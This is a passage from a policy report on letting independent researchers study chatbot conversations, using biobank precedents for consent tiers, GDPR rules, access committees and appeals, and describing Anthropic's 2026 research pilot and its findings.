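### What low withdrawal rates show

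Very few volunteers withdrew because of the reports about insurers. UK Biobank's *Oversight Committee Report* (2026) counts 31 confirmed withdrawals after those reports, and 166 after separate reports about researchers in China. In April 2026, people in China offered UK Biobank data for sale online, and the biobank wrote to all of the roughly 425,000 participants it could contact. By 22 May it had received 276 requests to withdraw, of which 158 were confirmed, 109 were pending and 9 had been reversed. About one in 2,700 of the people contacted had therefore withdrawn, a figure that would rise to about one in 1,600 if all the pending requests were confirmed.

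These numbers are good evidence that few participants were upset enough to leave, but weaker evidence that the rest approved. Some people probably didn't read the message, and others may have disliked what happened but still wanted to support medical research. Withdrawing also achieves little after a leak, since it can't retrieve a stolen copy. Barn points out that it can't remove someone's data from finished studies either. People who have lost mental capacity can't withdraw at all.

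The three counts aren't a reliable ranking of what angers people, either. UK Biobank wrote to all participants about the sale, but many may never have seen the reports on insurers. The May count was also early, taken only two weeks after the last letters went out.

Chatbot companies should be even more careful than biobanks when interpreting low opt-out rates. UK Biobank volunteers went to an assessment centre and gave blood, so they would probably remember taking part. People who accepted a chatbot's terms may not know that research is happening, and they can't object if they don't know. Before citing a low opt-out rate as evidence of support, a company should survey users to find out how many knew they had a choice.

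### What chat users have agreed to

Chatbot users accept terms of service that usually allow the company to use their conversations to run and improve its products. This permission is weaker than broad consent, because users don't accept the terms in order to support research.

The main companies also offer data settings, but these mostly cover model training. By late 2025, OpenAI trained on consumers' ChatGPT conversations unless they turned this off, and Google's Gemini had a similar setting for saved activity. Anthropic began asking consumers that autumn whether it could train on their chats and coding sessions, and showed existing users a switch that was already on. None of the three companies used these settings to ask users whether a university researcher could read their conversations.

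Permission to train on users' data is a poor substitute for asking whether researchers may study it. Somebody might refuse to help a company build its next product but gladly help a university find out whether the current one is harmful. The Danish results suggest this is common, since twice as many people wanted to be asked about each commercial project as about each public one. A user may also not mind software learning from a chat about their marriage but object to a stranger reading it.

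Anthropic's pilot with outside researchers relied on two different permissions. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026), the teams from Stanford and Oxford each studied about 250,000 Claude.ai conversations from people on the Free, Pro and Max plans, and Anthropic mentions no opt-in for these conversations. METR studied about 250,000 conversations from Claude Code, the company's programming tool, all from consumers who had opted in to letting Anthropic use their data to improve its models.

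The Claude Code sample therefore had the clearer permission, although users gave it for a different purpose. That sample may also be less representative, because programmers who refuse may work differently from those who agree. As Anthropic describes them, neither sample consisted of people who had agreed specifically to outside research. Using data without that specific agreement is easier to defend when researchers see only grouped results, as they did here, than when they read the conversations themselves, as they would in the example study.

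### European data protection law

In the European Union, an organisation can have a legal right to use people's data without asking their permission. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lists six legal bases for handling personal data, and consent is one of them. Another is "legitimate interests", which requires an organisation to weigh its purpose against the interests of the people concerned and gives them a right to object. The UK has kept similar rules. Barn explains that UK Biobank handles data on the basis of legitimate interests and the public interest in health research, so its consent forms serve an ethical purpose more than a legal one.

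The GDPR also generally allows organisations to do scientific research with data they collected for another purpose, if they have proper safeguards, such as collecting no more than they need. A chatbot company could plausibly use these rules to count how many people ask for help with cooking.

Counting delusions is harder because the GDPR gives extra protection to data about health, religion, political opinions and sex life. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that this protection extends to sensitive facts that someone could infer from other data, and a classifier that looks for signs of delusion makes that sort of inference. Even if the team receives only a total, the company has to handle sensitive data to produce it, so the company would need explicit consent or another exception, such as an EU or national law that permits the research.

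National laws differ on whether health researchers need explicit consent. *Data is the new oil* describes Ireland's rules, which require it but let people consent to a general area of research. Ploug and Holm reported in 2017 that researchers in Denmark could use health data without consent if it was anonymised first. That exception wouldn't help much with chats, which nobody can reliably anonymise. A company that wants to run one programme across Europe would probably do best to get explicit consent before letting anyone read sensitive conversations. The GDPR requires people to give consent through a clear action, so a paragraph in the terms or a switch that is on by default would not be enough.

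### People who can't agree through a setting

Users can't give permission for the people they write about. Biobanks have a similar problem, since a volunteer's genes reveal something about their relatives. It could be worse in the example study, because a user with a delusion might accuse a neighbour of poisoning them. The researchers would then read a false and damaging claim about someone who doesn't know about it, and contacting the neighbour would only spread the accusation. The researchers need to know that the user feared a neighbour, but not which one, so the company should replace names and addresses with general descriptions before the team sees the text.

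Children need separate treatment. By late 2025, Anthropic required users of Claude.ai to be at least 18, but OpenAI accepted users from 13. Where a company relies on consent, the GDPR requires a parent's agreement for children under 16, though countries can lower that age to 13. Texas had kept about five million blood spots from newborn babies, and the FBI used them in forensic research without asking the parents. Greely recounts that after parents found out, there was a lawsuit, the state passed a law requiring parents' consent, and the existing samples had to be burned.

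The simplest course for the example study is to leave out every account that the company knows or suspects to be a child's. The results would not cover teenagers, who may be at particular risk. A separate study could ask both the teenager and a parent for permission, but it should recruit families in general, because contacting the parents of children whose chats the company had flagged would reveal what those children had said in confidence.

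The company that makes a chatbot usually handles data from business accounts on behalf of the customer, so it can't decide on its own to share it. An employer could agree, but its employees might not feel free to refuse, and the chats may also contain trade secrets or information about clients. Anthropic left Team, Enterprise and API customers out of its pilot. The example team can also exclude business accounts with little loss, because it is studying personal use.

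### Data donation

Data donation gives the clearest permission. Researchers explain a specific study, and people who want to take part export their chats and hand them over. The company doesn't need to approve the project, and European users have a legal right to a copy of their data. The Rutgers panel showed that this can work on a large scale.

Users who donate an export of their chats often hand over years of conversations on all sorts of subjects, far more than most studies need. Researchers can collect less by giving donors software that runs on the donor's own computer, picks out the relevant chats, and lets the donor review them and remove anything private before they are sent. Donors will tend to remove the embarrassing parts, which is their right but makes the sample less representative. Their permission also doesn't cover the other people they mention in their chats.

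For the example team, donation is most useful for training the probe, since donors can allow the company to record activations from their conversations. The team would struggle to use donations to measure how common delusions are, because someone who believes a chatbot has chosen them for a secret mission may be very keen to donate, or may refuse because they suspect the researchers are part of a plot.

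### A choice screen for the example study

A chatbot company could combine consent by category with a limited form of meta-consent. The consent screen might begin: "Independent researchers study how this chatbot treats people. Some study sensitive subjects, such as mental illness, politics and crime. May they use your chats?" The examples are deliberately uncomfortable because UK Biobank's reassuring ones left volunteers unprepared for insurers' access to their data. The user would then pick one of four tiers.

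| Tier | What the user agrees to | What the example team could get |
|---|---|---|
| No outside research | Outside researchers get nothing from my chats | Nothing |
| Totals only | Software may sort my chats, including by signs of illness; researchers see only figures that cover many people | The number of conversations that show signs of delusion |
| Reading | Approved researchers may also read some of my chats, with names removed, in a system they can't copy them from | About 1,600 flagged conversations, and 400 that scored just below the classifier's threshold |
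| Reading and re-running | The company may also run those chats through the model again and share numbers from inside it, which might reveal what I wrote | 200 sets of activations |

A second question would cover researchers who work for companies, and users could answer "never", "ask me each time" or "allow". Below it, the screen would list the uses that no tier permits, including any use by insurers, advertisers or employers, and the training of commercial models. The example team could work within these limits because it would use these chats to test its probe rather than train it.

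The consent screen should have no option selected in advance, and users who skip it should count as having refused. The choice should apply only to new chats unless the user adds old ones, because few people remember everything they typed last year. Each chat should also have its own button to keep it out of research. The company can store the user's choice with every chat, as in dynamic consent, so that its software never shows researchers a chat they aren't allowed to see.

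The company has to show everyone this screen before it looks for signs of delusion. If it asked only the people it had flagged, they would learn from the request that a company thinks they are mentally ill, which could frighten anyone, especially someone who already feels watched. Asking early also makes people more likely to decide while they are well. The team could also leave out conversations from the first month after a user agreed, in case the illness influenced the decision.

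Users who change their minds should be able to move down a tier as easily as they moved up. The company would then remove their chats from the researchers' workspace and from future studies. It couldn't remove them from results the researchers had already published, and it should tell users this on the consent screen.

Requiring people to opt in would probably leave enough data. If one conversation in a thousand shows signs of delusion and the classifier detects 90% of those, the company has to search about 890,000 permitted conversations to find the 800 genuine cases the team needs. Even if only 5% of conversations came from people in the two reading tiers, the company would need about 18 million conversations in total, which a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users would reach within days. The team would need more conversations if long ones were scarce.

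Bias is the harder problem, because people who let researchers read their chats may differ from those who don't. The team can partly check for this by asking for the rate of flagged conversations in the totals-only tier and comparing it with the rate in the reading tiers. If the rates are far apart, the 800 conversations are a poor guide to everyone else's. Similar rates wouldn't rule out bias, because the chatbot might still respond differently to the two groups, and both rates leave out users who refused all research.

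## Reviewing an application for access

The consent screen for the example study promises users that only approved researchers will read their chats, so someone has to approve those researchers. UK Biobank applies the same test to universities, charities, governments and companies anywhere in the world. The applicant must be a bona fide researcher who wants the data for health-related research in the public interest. UK Biobank is currently closed to new applications and hopes to accept them again in late 2026. The procedure described here is the one it used before April 2026, when people in China offered its data for sale.

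### An application to UK Biobank

UK Biobank approves the institution first. According to the UK Biobank oversight report, an institution must show a track record of legitimate health research and operate from a country that follows international regulations and isn't under UK, US or EU sanctions.

Each researcher then registers with UK Biobank, providing a CV or a profile page on their institution's website, an institutional email address, and up to five peer-reviewed publications if they have any. Staff confirm that the researcher works where they say they do and run their name through sanctions-checking software.

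The team next describes its project. UK Biobank's *Completing your data access application form* allows up to 2,000 characters on how the research relates to health and another 2,000 on how it serves the public. In-house scientists judge whether the work could benefit society and whether it avoids harm, such as reinforcing stereotypes about particular groups. They don't try to improve the research. UK Biobank's *Access Procedures* (2022) tells reviewers not to second-guess an applicant's science unless the proposal is "potentially untenable, absurd or unethical".

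Most UK Biobank projects don't need their own approval from a research ethics committee. The Health Research Authority's *Our response to concerns over UK Biobank data* explains that a committee approved the biobank as a whole, on condition that it follows its vetting process. Projects that would contact participants again need separate ethical clearance. Ethox, a bioethics centre at Oxford, advises on applications, and its director attends access committee meetings.

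UK Biobank staff can approve a straightforward application themselves and list it for the committee's information, or send it back for changes. If they want to refuse it, they must take it to the committee, which has to give reasons for a refusal. They also refer anything unusual or contentious to the committee. The committee can consult the Ethics Advisory Committee or a group of participants, and sends the case to UK Biobank's board if its members can't agree. An AI company should copy the rule that staff can't refuse an application alone, because it stops one nervous employee from quietly blocking a study. Staff could still wear an applicant down with repeated requests for changes, so the company should limit those too.

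After approval, the institution has 90 days to pay the fees and sign the material transfer agreement. UK Biobank refuses to negotiate this contract because it wants to treat all applicants equally. A fixed contract would be even more useful at an AI company, which might otherwise offer friendly researchers better terms than it offers critics.

Access lasts three years. Every year, the institution reports on its progress, confirms that everyone using the data is registered, and declares that it is keeping to the contract. UK Biobank compares the project's publications and patents with the approved purpose, and checks their authors against the list of approved researchers. If something doesn't match, it asks for an explanation. These checks can only catch what researchers make public, so they would probably miss someone who misuses health data to set insurance prices.

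### From hypotheses to exploration

When UK Biobank opened to researchers in 2012, applicants had to name a question in advance and received the specific data needed to answer it. In 2016–17, after the biobank had produced genetic data on its participants, the committee also began accepting exploratory projects, which use much broader datasets to look for questions worth testing. This suited genetics, where researchers typically check millions of variants for links to a disease without guessing beforehand which ones matter.

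The change left reviewers with less to check. A reviewer can ask why a team testing whether a certain gene raises the risk of asthma needs brain scans, but almost any data might be relevant to a team trying to find out what causes asthma. UK Biobank still required a definable scope and ruled out applications "to study anything about everything", but researchers could apply to extend their scope later. A broad purpose also weakens the yearly comparison, since more papers will fit that purpose.

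Under the Five Safes, a custodian that relaxes its control over projects should tighten its control over something else. UK Biobank instead spent about seven years, until 2024, approving broad projects while still letting researchers download most of its data. Applications from abroad increased substantially during this time.

AI safety researchers also need to explore data without a hypothesis, because they can't write one about a harm they haven't noticed yet. A company could allow open-ended questions about grouped results, where the risk to users is low, and require a specific question before anyone reads conversations.

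### Two American designs

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) holds genetic data from many studies in a database called dbGaP. Committees of government staff decide who may use each dataset. A senior researcher applies, an official at their institution co-signs, and the committee mainly checks whether the proposed use fits what the study's participants agreed to.

An international group of genomics organisations created the Data Use Ontology, a standard set of codes for the conditions on using a dataset. One code allows any research, another limits the data to health research, and others restrict it to one disease or to non-profit users. If a dataset carries the codes for diabetes research and non-profit use, software can accept a university's diabetes project and reject a drug company's diabetes project or a university's schizophrenia project.

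Codes like these might not have protected the Havasupai, because they depend on who writes them. Someone who coded the tribe's samples from the broadly worded consent form would have allowed the schizophrenia study.

All of Us, an NIH programme that is collecting health data from at least a million Americans, approves researchers without reviewing each of their projects in advance. The researcher's institution signs an agreement, and the researcher proves their identity, completes training and accepts a code of conduct. They can then start as many projects as they like on the programme's platform. They must describe each project publicly, and a board can examine any that cause concern, such as research that might stigmatise a group. Researchers can start work quickly under this system, but they may have seen the data by the time anyone objects to a project.

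Our Future Health, a British research programme, combines the two approaches. It registers researchers first, and then an Access Board that includes members of the public decides on each study.

| Design | What reviewers approve in advance | Where it could suit an AI company |
|---|---|---|
| UK Biobank | Institution, researcher and project | Reading conversations; seeing model internals |
| NIH | Each use of each dataset, against the consent for that dataset | Enforcing the choices users made on the consent screen |
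| All of Us | Institution and researcher | Asking questions that return only grouped results |

A company could use all three. Software would remove the chats of users who hadn't agreed to a given kind of research. Registered researchers could request counts without committee review, and a committee would review the projects that expose people or the model.

Approving people in advance would also help evaluators who test models before release. They may get only about a week, which leaves no time for a committee to vet them. The company could approve the organisation and its staff months earlier, then confirm the scope of the work when the model is ready.

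### How well committees perform

Some of the best figures on an access committee come from a 2013 paper by Erin Ramos and colleagues in the American Journal of Human Genetics. The NIH committee they studied controlled access to data from six genetic studies. It received 945 requests between 2007 and 2011 and approved 749, or 79%. Its median time to approve a request fell from 14 days in 2007 to 8 days in 2011. Nine approved users were involved in eight breaches of the conditions of access. Most of the breaches were procedural, and none violated participants' confidentiality.

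UK Biobank took much longer than the NIH committee. The Medicines Discovery Catapult's *Data Access Quick Guide UK Biobank* (2020) put the whole process at about 19 weeks when everything went well, and UK Biobank was aiming for 12 by the end of that year. In its 2022 procedures, UK Biobank promised a decision in "a matter of weeks" for most applications. The two reviews are not quite comparable, because the NIH committee was matching requests to the conditions on a few datasets, while UK Biobank was judging whether research served the public. Still, the difference suggests that reviews are faster when the question is narrow.

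Evidence on consistency is thinner, and the best-known example comes from ethics boards. In 2006, Lee Green and colleagues reported sending one low-risk study to the boards at 43 US veterans' health sites. Thirty-one boards required a full review, ten required a quicker one, one exempted the study from review, and one rejected it as too dangerous. An access programme with a single committee avoids disagreement between boards, but that committee might still treat similar applications differently from one month to the next.

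Translating datasets' conditions and research proposals into codes that software can compare might help reviewers. Moran Cabili and colleagues tested this in 2021 at the Broad Institute, an American research centre that had built such software. They translated the conditions on 118 of 123 datasets and all 52 research proposals, and the software agreed with the human committee in every case they compared. That is a strong result for routine review. But the software couldn't check whether the proposals were accurate, and the test compared its decisions only with the committee's, so it couldn't show whether the committee had been right.

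None of these studies measured how many dishonest applicants were approved. An approval rate of 79% could mean that a committee reviews applications carefully, or that it rejects the badly written ones and would approve a dishonest one if it were written well.

### Testing the vetting

In October 2024, the Guardian reported that undercover recordings showed members of a "race science" group talking about having UK Biobank data. Race science is the discredited attempt to rank races by inborn abilities such as intelligence, and UK Biobank forbids using its data for this purpose.

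UK Biobank's *A message to our participants* (2024) rejected the story, saying that UK Biobank had never approved any of the people named and had blocked the group because its members weren't bona fide researchers. A specialist firm had searched the internet and the dark web and found nothing of concern. The recorded conversation mentioned a file type that UK Biobank doesn't use, so its analysts thought the group probably had summary statistics that anyone could download. One member had previously claimed to have access while still trying to get it.

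The point about the file type is sound, and people do exaggerate to impress visitors. But the denial mostly addresses whether UK Biobank approved the group, and the group's members could have got the data from someone else. Two of the three datasets offered for sale in 2026 got out because people who weren't registered on the projects used a registered colleague's account. The search of the dark web is also weaker evidence than it seemed at the time, because UK Biobank's own monitoring missed the 2026 listings, which it learned about from an anonymous email.

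The vetting therefore probably worked in 2024, but it couldn't control what approved researchers did with the data or their passwords. *How to strengthen health data research following the UK Biobank incident* (Jefferson and Smith, 2026) notes that accredited institutions had obtained the 2026 data legitimately before someone misused it. *Ethics of Health Data Infrastructures* (Inoue and Viberg Johansson, 2026) concludes from the same events that custodians must keep overseeing research after they grant access.

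Critics think the vetting itself is weak. *The consolidated list of unanswered questions for UK Biobank* (2026), by the British medical privacy campaign group medConfidential, maintains that UK Biobank did give data to a project run by eugenicists, through a company registered in Wyoming, where company owners can stay anonymous. It also describes an approved company that appeared to have two employees and a registered office in a Californian house, and that advertised AI services to insurers and the finance industry. UK Biobank says it checks everyone against sanctions lists, but medConfidential says UK Biobank sent data to an organisation already under sanctions.

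These are a campaigner's allegations, and medConfidential found the Californian company by looking at a handful of projects. A small company can also do real research. But anyone could have found most of these facts with a quick search, so UK Biobank should be able to say what it knew when it approved the applications. Outsiders could check the projects only because UK Biobank publishes a list of them. medConfidential says UK Biobank added no new projects to that list from July 2024 until some time in mid-2025, while it continued to approve them.

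medConfidential also complains that the public version of the application form has shrunk from three and a half pages to one. On it, applicants confirm that their research is health-related by choosing "Yes" or "Not sure". UK Biobank's guidance asks for several hundred words of explanation as well, so the length of the form isn't much of a problem. The bigger weakness is that almost all the information comes from the applicant.

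A university post does not guarantee that an applicant will follow the conditions of access, even though access committees trust senior academics. In 2022, Cleveland State University dismissed a tenured professor who had used NIH genetic data for research on race and intelligence, after NIH found that the professor had broken its conditions.

Caixin's *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026), a Chinese news report from November, says that UK Biobank now plans to fully check researchers' and institutions' identity, qualifications and ability to manage data, and to be stricter with existing users. In *UKB-RAP*, Collins (2026) promised to restore access only to those who were up to date with training, annual reports and deletion of old data.

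### Who counts as a safety researcher

UK Biobank's test for institutions would exclude many AI safety researchers. Some work at young, small non-profits, some at companies that sell evaluations, and some on their own with a grant. Much of their work appears on websites instead of in journals. Harrington and Vermeulen point out a similar problem in EU law, which ties researcher status to organisations whose main goal is research or teaching. This can leave out groups that also campaign, which do much of the work on AI's effects on society.

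A company could accept applications from researchers regardless of where they work, provided each has an organisation that can sign the contract, supervise the work and face consequences if something goes wrong. This could be a university, a non-profit or an evaluation company. Someone who works alone could find a host, such as a university department that agrees to take responsibility for the project. The committee would then judge the applicant's skill from previous work of any kind and two references. It would also check their identity, funding and other jobs using sources the applicant didn't supply. Given what happened with the Californian company, it should also find out who owns any business that applies.

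This would shut out a few capable people who can't find a host, and established organisations might decline to host someone with unpopular views. The committee could keep a list of willing hosts, but some exclusion is better than having nobody to hold responsible when researchers can read other people's private conversations.

**Competitors.** UK Biobank gives drug companies the same access as universities, which works because it doesn't make drugs itself. An AI company needs stricter rules, because researchers who work for a rival could learn how its model is built or use its customers' chats to improve the rival's product. The company could let them see aggregate results but not conversations or model internals, and apply the same rule to anyone a rival currently pays. Money from a rival's charitable foundation shouldn't disqualify a university team, but the team should declare it. The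 rule needs a narrow definition of "rival", since large AI companies sell so many products that nearly any technology firm could count as one.

**Dangerous findings.** A study of how users get round a chatbot's safeguards could teach other people to do the same, but refusing all such studies would leave the weaknesses for criminals to find. The committee should ask whether the team could answer its question with less dangerous material. Before work starts, the committee and the team should agree how the team will report its findings. Security researchers commonly give a software company about 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish it. A similar delay would work here, as long as it ends on a set date whether or not the company has fixed the problem. The committee should refuse any project whose main product would be a method of causing harm.

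A company that wants to block a critic's study is more likely to call it badly designed, or to say that its results would mislead the public, than to admit its motive. UK Biobank's rule against second-guessing the science is a useful defence against this, but the committee still needs to check that a study has some chance of answering its question, because users shouldn't give up privacy for a study that can't.

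When a critic of the product applies, the committee could also imagine the same application from a team that expected to praise it. If the committee would approve that application, it should approve the critic's. It should give no weight to bad publicity, lost sales or the risk of lawsuits. Publishing every refusal with its reasons, as well as the approvals, would let outsiders see whether critics are refused more often, although who appoints the committee matters even more.

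### Deadlines and appeals

UK Biobank gives applicants three months to ask it to reconsider a refusal, and aims to respond within another three. The access committee or the board reconsiders the application, so applicants may be appealing to the people who turned them down. If the refusal stands, applicants normally can't submit the same proposal again for a year.

That is slow even for medicine. An AI company might replace its model twice in that time and retire the version the study needs. The committee also meets only every three months, so a difficult application that just misses a meeting must wait nearly that long for a decision.

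A company could give itself 5 working days to say whether an application is complete, and 20 more to decide. To meet these deadlines, it would need a committee that meets every fortnight. It could ask for changes once, and the deadline would be paused only while the applicant was making them. If the company missed the deadline, the case would go straight to appeal. The application shouldn't be approved automatically, even though that would put more pressure on the company, because users shouldn't lose their privacy over a committee's delay.

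Someone who had no part in the first decision should hear the appeal, also within 20 working days. In 2024, Harrington and Vermeulen found that few AI developers had adequate appeals even for researchers whose accounts they had suspended, so most companies would have to build an appeals process from scratch. The company should also keep the relevant version of the model from the day it receives an application until the research or the appeal is over, so that it can't block the research by delaying until that version is gone.

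### A decision on the example study

The example team has cut its request to 2,000 conversations and 200 sets of activations. Suppose its four members are at one university, one of them is also a paid consultant for a rival AI developer, and the team wants to quote from the chats in its paper. Because the study concerns mental illness, staff send the request to the full committee. The committee seeks advice from a panel of users that includes people who have experienced psychosis, then issues a one-page decision.

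| Item | Decision |
|---|---|
| Outcome | The committee approves the study in three stages and refuses permission to quote from conversations. |
| Purpose | The team will find out how often users show signs of delusion and whether the chatbot encourages them. The answers could help the company and others protect these users. |
| Applicants | The university accepts responsibility for the team. Three members may take part. The fourth may not see conversations or activations while a rival pays them. |
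| Permission | The team may use only chats from adults with personal accounts who agreed to reading. For activations, they must also have agreed to re-running. |
| Stage 1 | The company supplies the number of flagged conversations in each consent tier. The team reads 200 flagged conversations to see how many are genuine. |
| Stage 2 | If at least half are genuine, the team reads up to 1,400 more, plus 400 from just below the threshold. If fewer are, it must revise the classifier or explain why it needs a larger sample. |
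| Stage 3 | Once its probe works on invented or donated chats, the team receives compressed activations from one layer for 200 of the conversations it has already read. |
| Reason for refusing quotations | Users agreed that researchers could read their chats in a system they can't copy them from. The team may describe patterns and write invented examples. |
| Other conditions | The university's ethics board approves the study before stage 1. The team doesn't try to identify or contact anyone. If a chat suggests that someone is in danger, the team tells a named clinician at the company, who follows a written procedure. |
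| Company's objection | The company said that the findings could damage its reputation and lead to lawsuits. The committee gave this no weight. |
| Time limits | Access lasts 12 months. The company keeps this version of the model until stage 3 ends. The team reports after each stage, and may appeal within 20 working days. |

Releasing the data in stages gives the committee a better check than UK Biobank's yearly reports. After 200 conversations, the committee can compare what the team did with what it promised, while the team still can't access most of the data. The stages also slow the team down, so staff should be able to release the next batch themselves when the team has met the condition. The committee would need to meet again only if the team wanted to change the plan.

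Requiring half the flagged conversations to be genuine is a judgement, and another committee might require only a third. With a strict definition of delusion and a rare problem, the team could easily fall short on its first attempt. It should then fix the classifier before reading more private conversations, and the committee shouldn't treat the shortfall as a reason to end the study.

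## Analysing user conversations inside a controlled environment

The committee has approved the example team to read up to 2,000 conversations in a system that prevents copying. Custodians have built such systems in different ways, and the most important difference for a safety study is how much the researcher can see.

| Setting | What the researcher sees | Who or what examines the records | How the researcher can spot a mistake |
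|---|---|---|---|
| Standard trusted research environment (TRE) | Individual records, on a remote screen | The researcher | By looking at the records |
| OpenSAFELY | Dummy data, then results | The researcher's code, running out of sight | By testing the code on dummy data, or from odd results |
| Anthropic Insights | Groups, descriptions and counts | Claude, answering the researcher's questions | By testing the questions on public chats, or from odd results |

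### Viewing records on a remote screen

*OpenSAFELY* (Nab, Schaffer and colleagues, 2024) describes how a typical TRE works. An approved researcher logs in to a remote desktop, a computer in the custodian's data centre whose screen appears on the researcher's own machine. There the researcher can open the dataset, run statistical software on it and look at individual records when a result seems odd.

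A TRE for conversations could work the same way. A researcher would open a chat, read it, enter a judgement in a form, and later ask to export a table of those judgements. If a classifier had flagged a horror story as a delusion, the researcher would notice within seconds. But the researcher would also have read a stranger's private conversation, and could remember it or photograph the screen. A TRE mainly stops people from copying records in bulk, so it protects a whole dataset better than it protects a single conversation.

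### Sending code to the records

OpenSAFELY keeps the records out of researchers' sight. It covers the general practice records of more than 99% of people in England, and a study on it goes through six steps:

1. The researcher writes a dataset definition, which states whom to study and what to record about them. It usually relies on codelists, which are lists of the medical codes that count as a condition such as high blood pressure.
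2. The software uses the definition to generate dummy data, which have the same structure as the real dataset but describe nobody.
3. The researcher writes and tests the analysis code on the dummy data, outside the secure environment.
4. The researcher uploads the code to GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code, and submits it through OpenSAFELY's own site, which keeps a public log of everything that runs on real data.
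5. The platform runs the code on the real records, and the researcher views only the resulting tables and graphs.
6. The researcher asks to release the results, and staff check them first.

OpenSAFELY requires researchers to publish their code with their results, and no later than 12 months after running it on real data. Nab and colleagues counted 59 completed OpenSAFELY papers by January 2024, all with public code, compared with fewer than 0.5% of papers in medicine as a whole. An AI company could keep a similar public log in any of the three settings, because questions put to a model are as easy to publish as code.

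Researchers find it harder to fix problems in data they can't look at. The dummy data don't reproduce the real relationships between variables, so a team can't use them to find out in advance whether a study is feasible. According to the data statement in *Ursodeoxycholic acid and severe COVID-19 outcomes in a cohort study*, however, developers and lead researchers at Oxford's Bennett Institute who hold contracts with NHS England can access the tables of patient records to build the tools that everyone else uses. Names and NHS numbers in those tables are replaced by codes.

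OpenSAFELY's method depends on a diagnosis code meaning the same thing in a dummy record as in a real one. Even with codes, definitions cause problems. Nab and colleagues cite an attempt to reproduce a study of lung disease in which the new sample differed in size by 26%, partly because the original team hadn't listed its codes. Conversations are free text with no codes, like the doctors' notes that OpenSAFELY leaves out, so a person or a model has to read each one and decide what it is about. A program that counts conversations labelled "delusion" could run without errors on invented chats and still give a useless answer on real ones because the labels were wrong.

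### Letting a model do the reading

Anthropic Insights gives the job of reading to Claude. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, explain the method under the system's old name:

1. The company draws a sample of conversations.
2. Claude answers a set of questions, called facets, about each one. A facet can be open ("What task is the user working on?"), offer fixed categories or ask for a rating. Ordinary software handles simple facts such as the number of messages.
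3. The system counts the answers to questions with fixed categories or ratings.
4. It turns each open answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the answer's meaning. An algorithm called k-means then puts answers with similar embeddings into the same cluster.
5. Claude writes a title and description for each cluster, with instructions to leave out private details, and arranges the clusters under broader headings.
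6. The system drops clusters that contain too few users or conversations, and Claude removes any whose description still gives away something private.

Researchers receive the descriptions, the size of each cluster, and tables that relate one facet to another, such as how many turns the high-stakes conversations had. Tamkin and colleagues estimated that a run on 100,000 conversations costs about $49, so a company can afford to analyse far more conversations than people could read.

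To test the system, Anthropic staff read 200 conversations and judged that Claude had summarised 96% accurately. Most errors were omissions in summaries of long conversations on several subjects. Tamkin and colleagues also generated 19,476 artificial chats on known topics, and the system put 94% of them under the right heading. Its accuracy was 84% on a second set about harmful subjects, though the researchers attribute part of the drop to the quality of the artificial chats.

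These figures are weak evidence about the example study. Anthropic warns that they come from questions about a conversation's topic, and that the original tests didn't cover questions about how the model behaved or how the user felt. The example team wants to ask both kinds of question. The conversations it studies are also likely to be long, and the summaries failed most often on long conversations.

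Tamkin and colleagues add that the system is no use for finding rare behaviour, such as a single case of extreme misuse, because it looks for patterns across many conversations. Delusion may be common enough to count. At a rate of one in a thousand, a sample of 250,000 would contain about 250 cases, although dividing them by country and conversation length could leave some groups below the minimum size.

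### The 2026 pilot

Anthropic began its pilot in February 2026 with three outside research groups: Stanford's Social and Language Technologies Lab, Oxford's Human Information Processing Lab and METR. It first sent them a primer on what the tool could do. Each group submitted a proposal with its research questions and the facets it wanted Claude to answer. Anthropic's Societal Impacts team then helped the groups put their questions into a form the tool could run, and assessed the proposals for legal risk.

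The groups next tried their questions on WildChat, where they could check Claude's answers against the text of the conversations. They could revise the questions once more before Anthropic's legal and privacy teams reviewed the final version, using the standards they apply to the company's own research. Anthropic then ran each group's questions on its own sample of about 250,000 conversations from April and May. METR's sample of coding sessions came from the weeks before and after the release of a new Claude model, so that METR could compare the two periods.

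Anthropic's staff checked the results before giving them to the groups. The groups then had about 60 days to analyse the results and send a first write-up. Anthropic reviewed the write-ups for accuracy and asked for some corrections to how they described the tool.

The outside groups had fewer chances to revise their questions than Anthropic's own researchers, who reword theirs many times over several weeks. Anthropic says it couldn't offer outsiders the same because it would have had to repeat the privacy review each time it shared a dataset. Even with a single main run for each group, it found that the pilot was slow and took a lot of staff time.

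### What the groups found

Stanford published its results in November 2026. *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 249,834 Claude.ai conversations from 25 April to 9 May. It used 17 facets to examine what work people bring to Claude, who stays in charge of it, and where things go wrong.

The researchers sorted tasks by how much harm a mistake could do. They rated 44% as consequential, meaning they affected outsiders, were hard to undo or had a large effect inside an organisation. They rated another 12%, such as contracts and regulatory filings, as high-stakes. In legal and financial guidance, the high-stakes share was about 24%. People also put more effort into these tasks. Conversations averaged 6.5 turns for trivial work and 12.4 for high-stakes work.

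The combined figure of 56% excludes the 34% of conversations that had no task to rate. Consequential and high-stakes work makes up about 37% of all conversations. Anthropic therefore overstates the share when it reports in its summary that over half of Claude conversations involved people delegating consequential tasks.

People led the work in 72% of conversations, while Claude worked alone or with very little human input in 18%. The second figure was 59% for making presentation slides and 5% for personal medical guidance. Claude taught the user something in 67% of the conversations that Shao and colleagues assessed for teaching, or 47% of the whole sample. Claude taught at similar rates across the 19 countries compared, but users in countries better prepared for AI were more likely to ask for explanations and less likely to use an answer unchanged.

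Shao and colleagues found friction in 49.7% of conversations. They define it as anything that slows the user's progress, including vague requests and rounds of clarification as well as false answers. The model alone caused 39% of these cases and the user alone caused 19%. In the remaining 42%, a problem on one side made a problem on the other worse, typically when a user left something out and Claude guessed wrong. Users tried to fix the problem 79% of the time. Users who challenged Claude's reasoning did particularly well, getting a useful outcome in 82% of cases.

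Oxford and METR have released only early results, which Anthropic reported in August without detailed figures. On 2 December 2026, Anthropic's page still described both write-ups as unfinished. Oxford, which is studying how users feel during a conversation, found that users were more positive when Claude was warm and that they pushed back when Claude refused or disagreed. These results don't show whether Claude's behaviour influenced users or the reverse.

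METR is estimating how much time coding agents save. It compares how long a task took with AI to Claude's estimate of how long it would have taken without AI, and its early results suggest that newer models save more time. In June, Anthropic published its own work on a similar subject, *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which analyses about 400,000 coding sessions. Once METR publishes, readers will be able to compare an outsider's conclusions with the company's on closely related data.

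### How a badly worded question creates a false category

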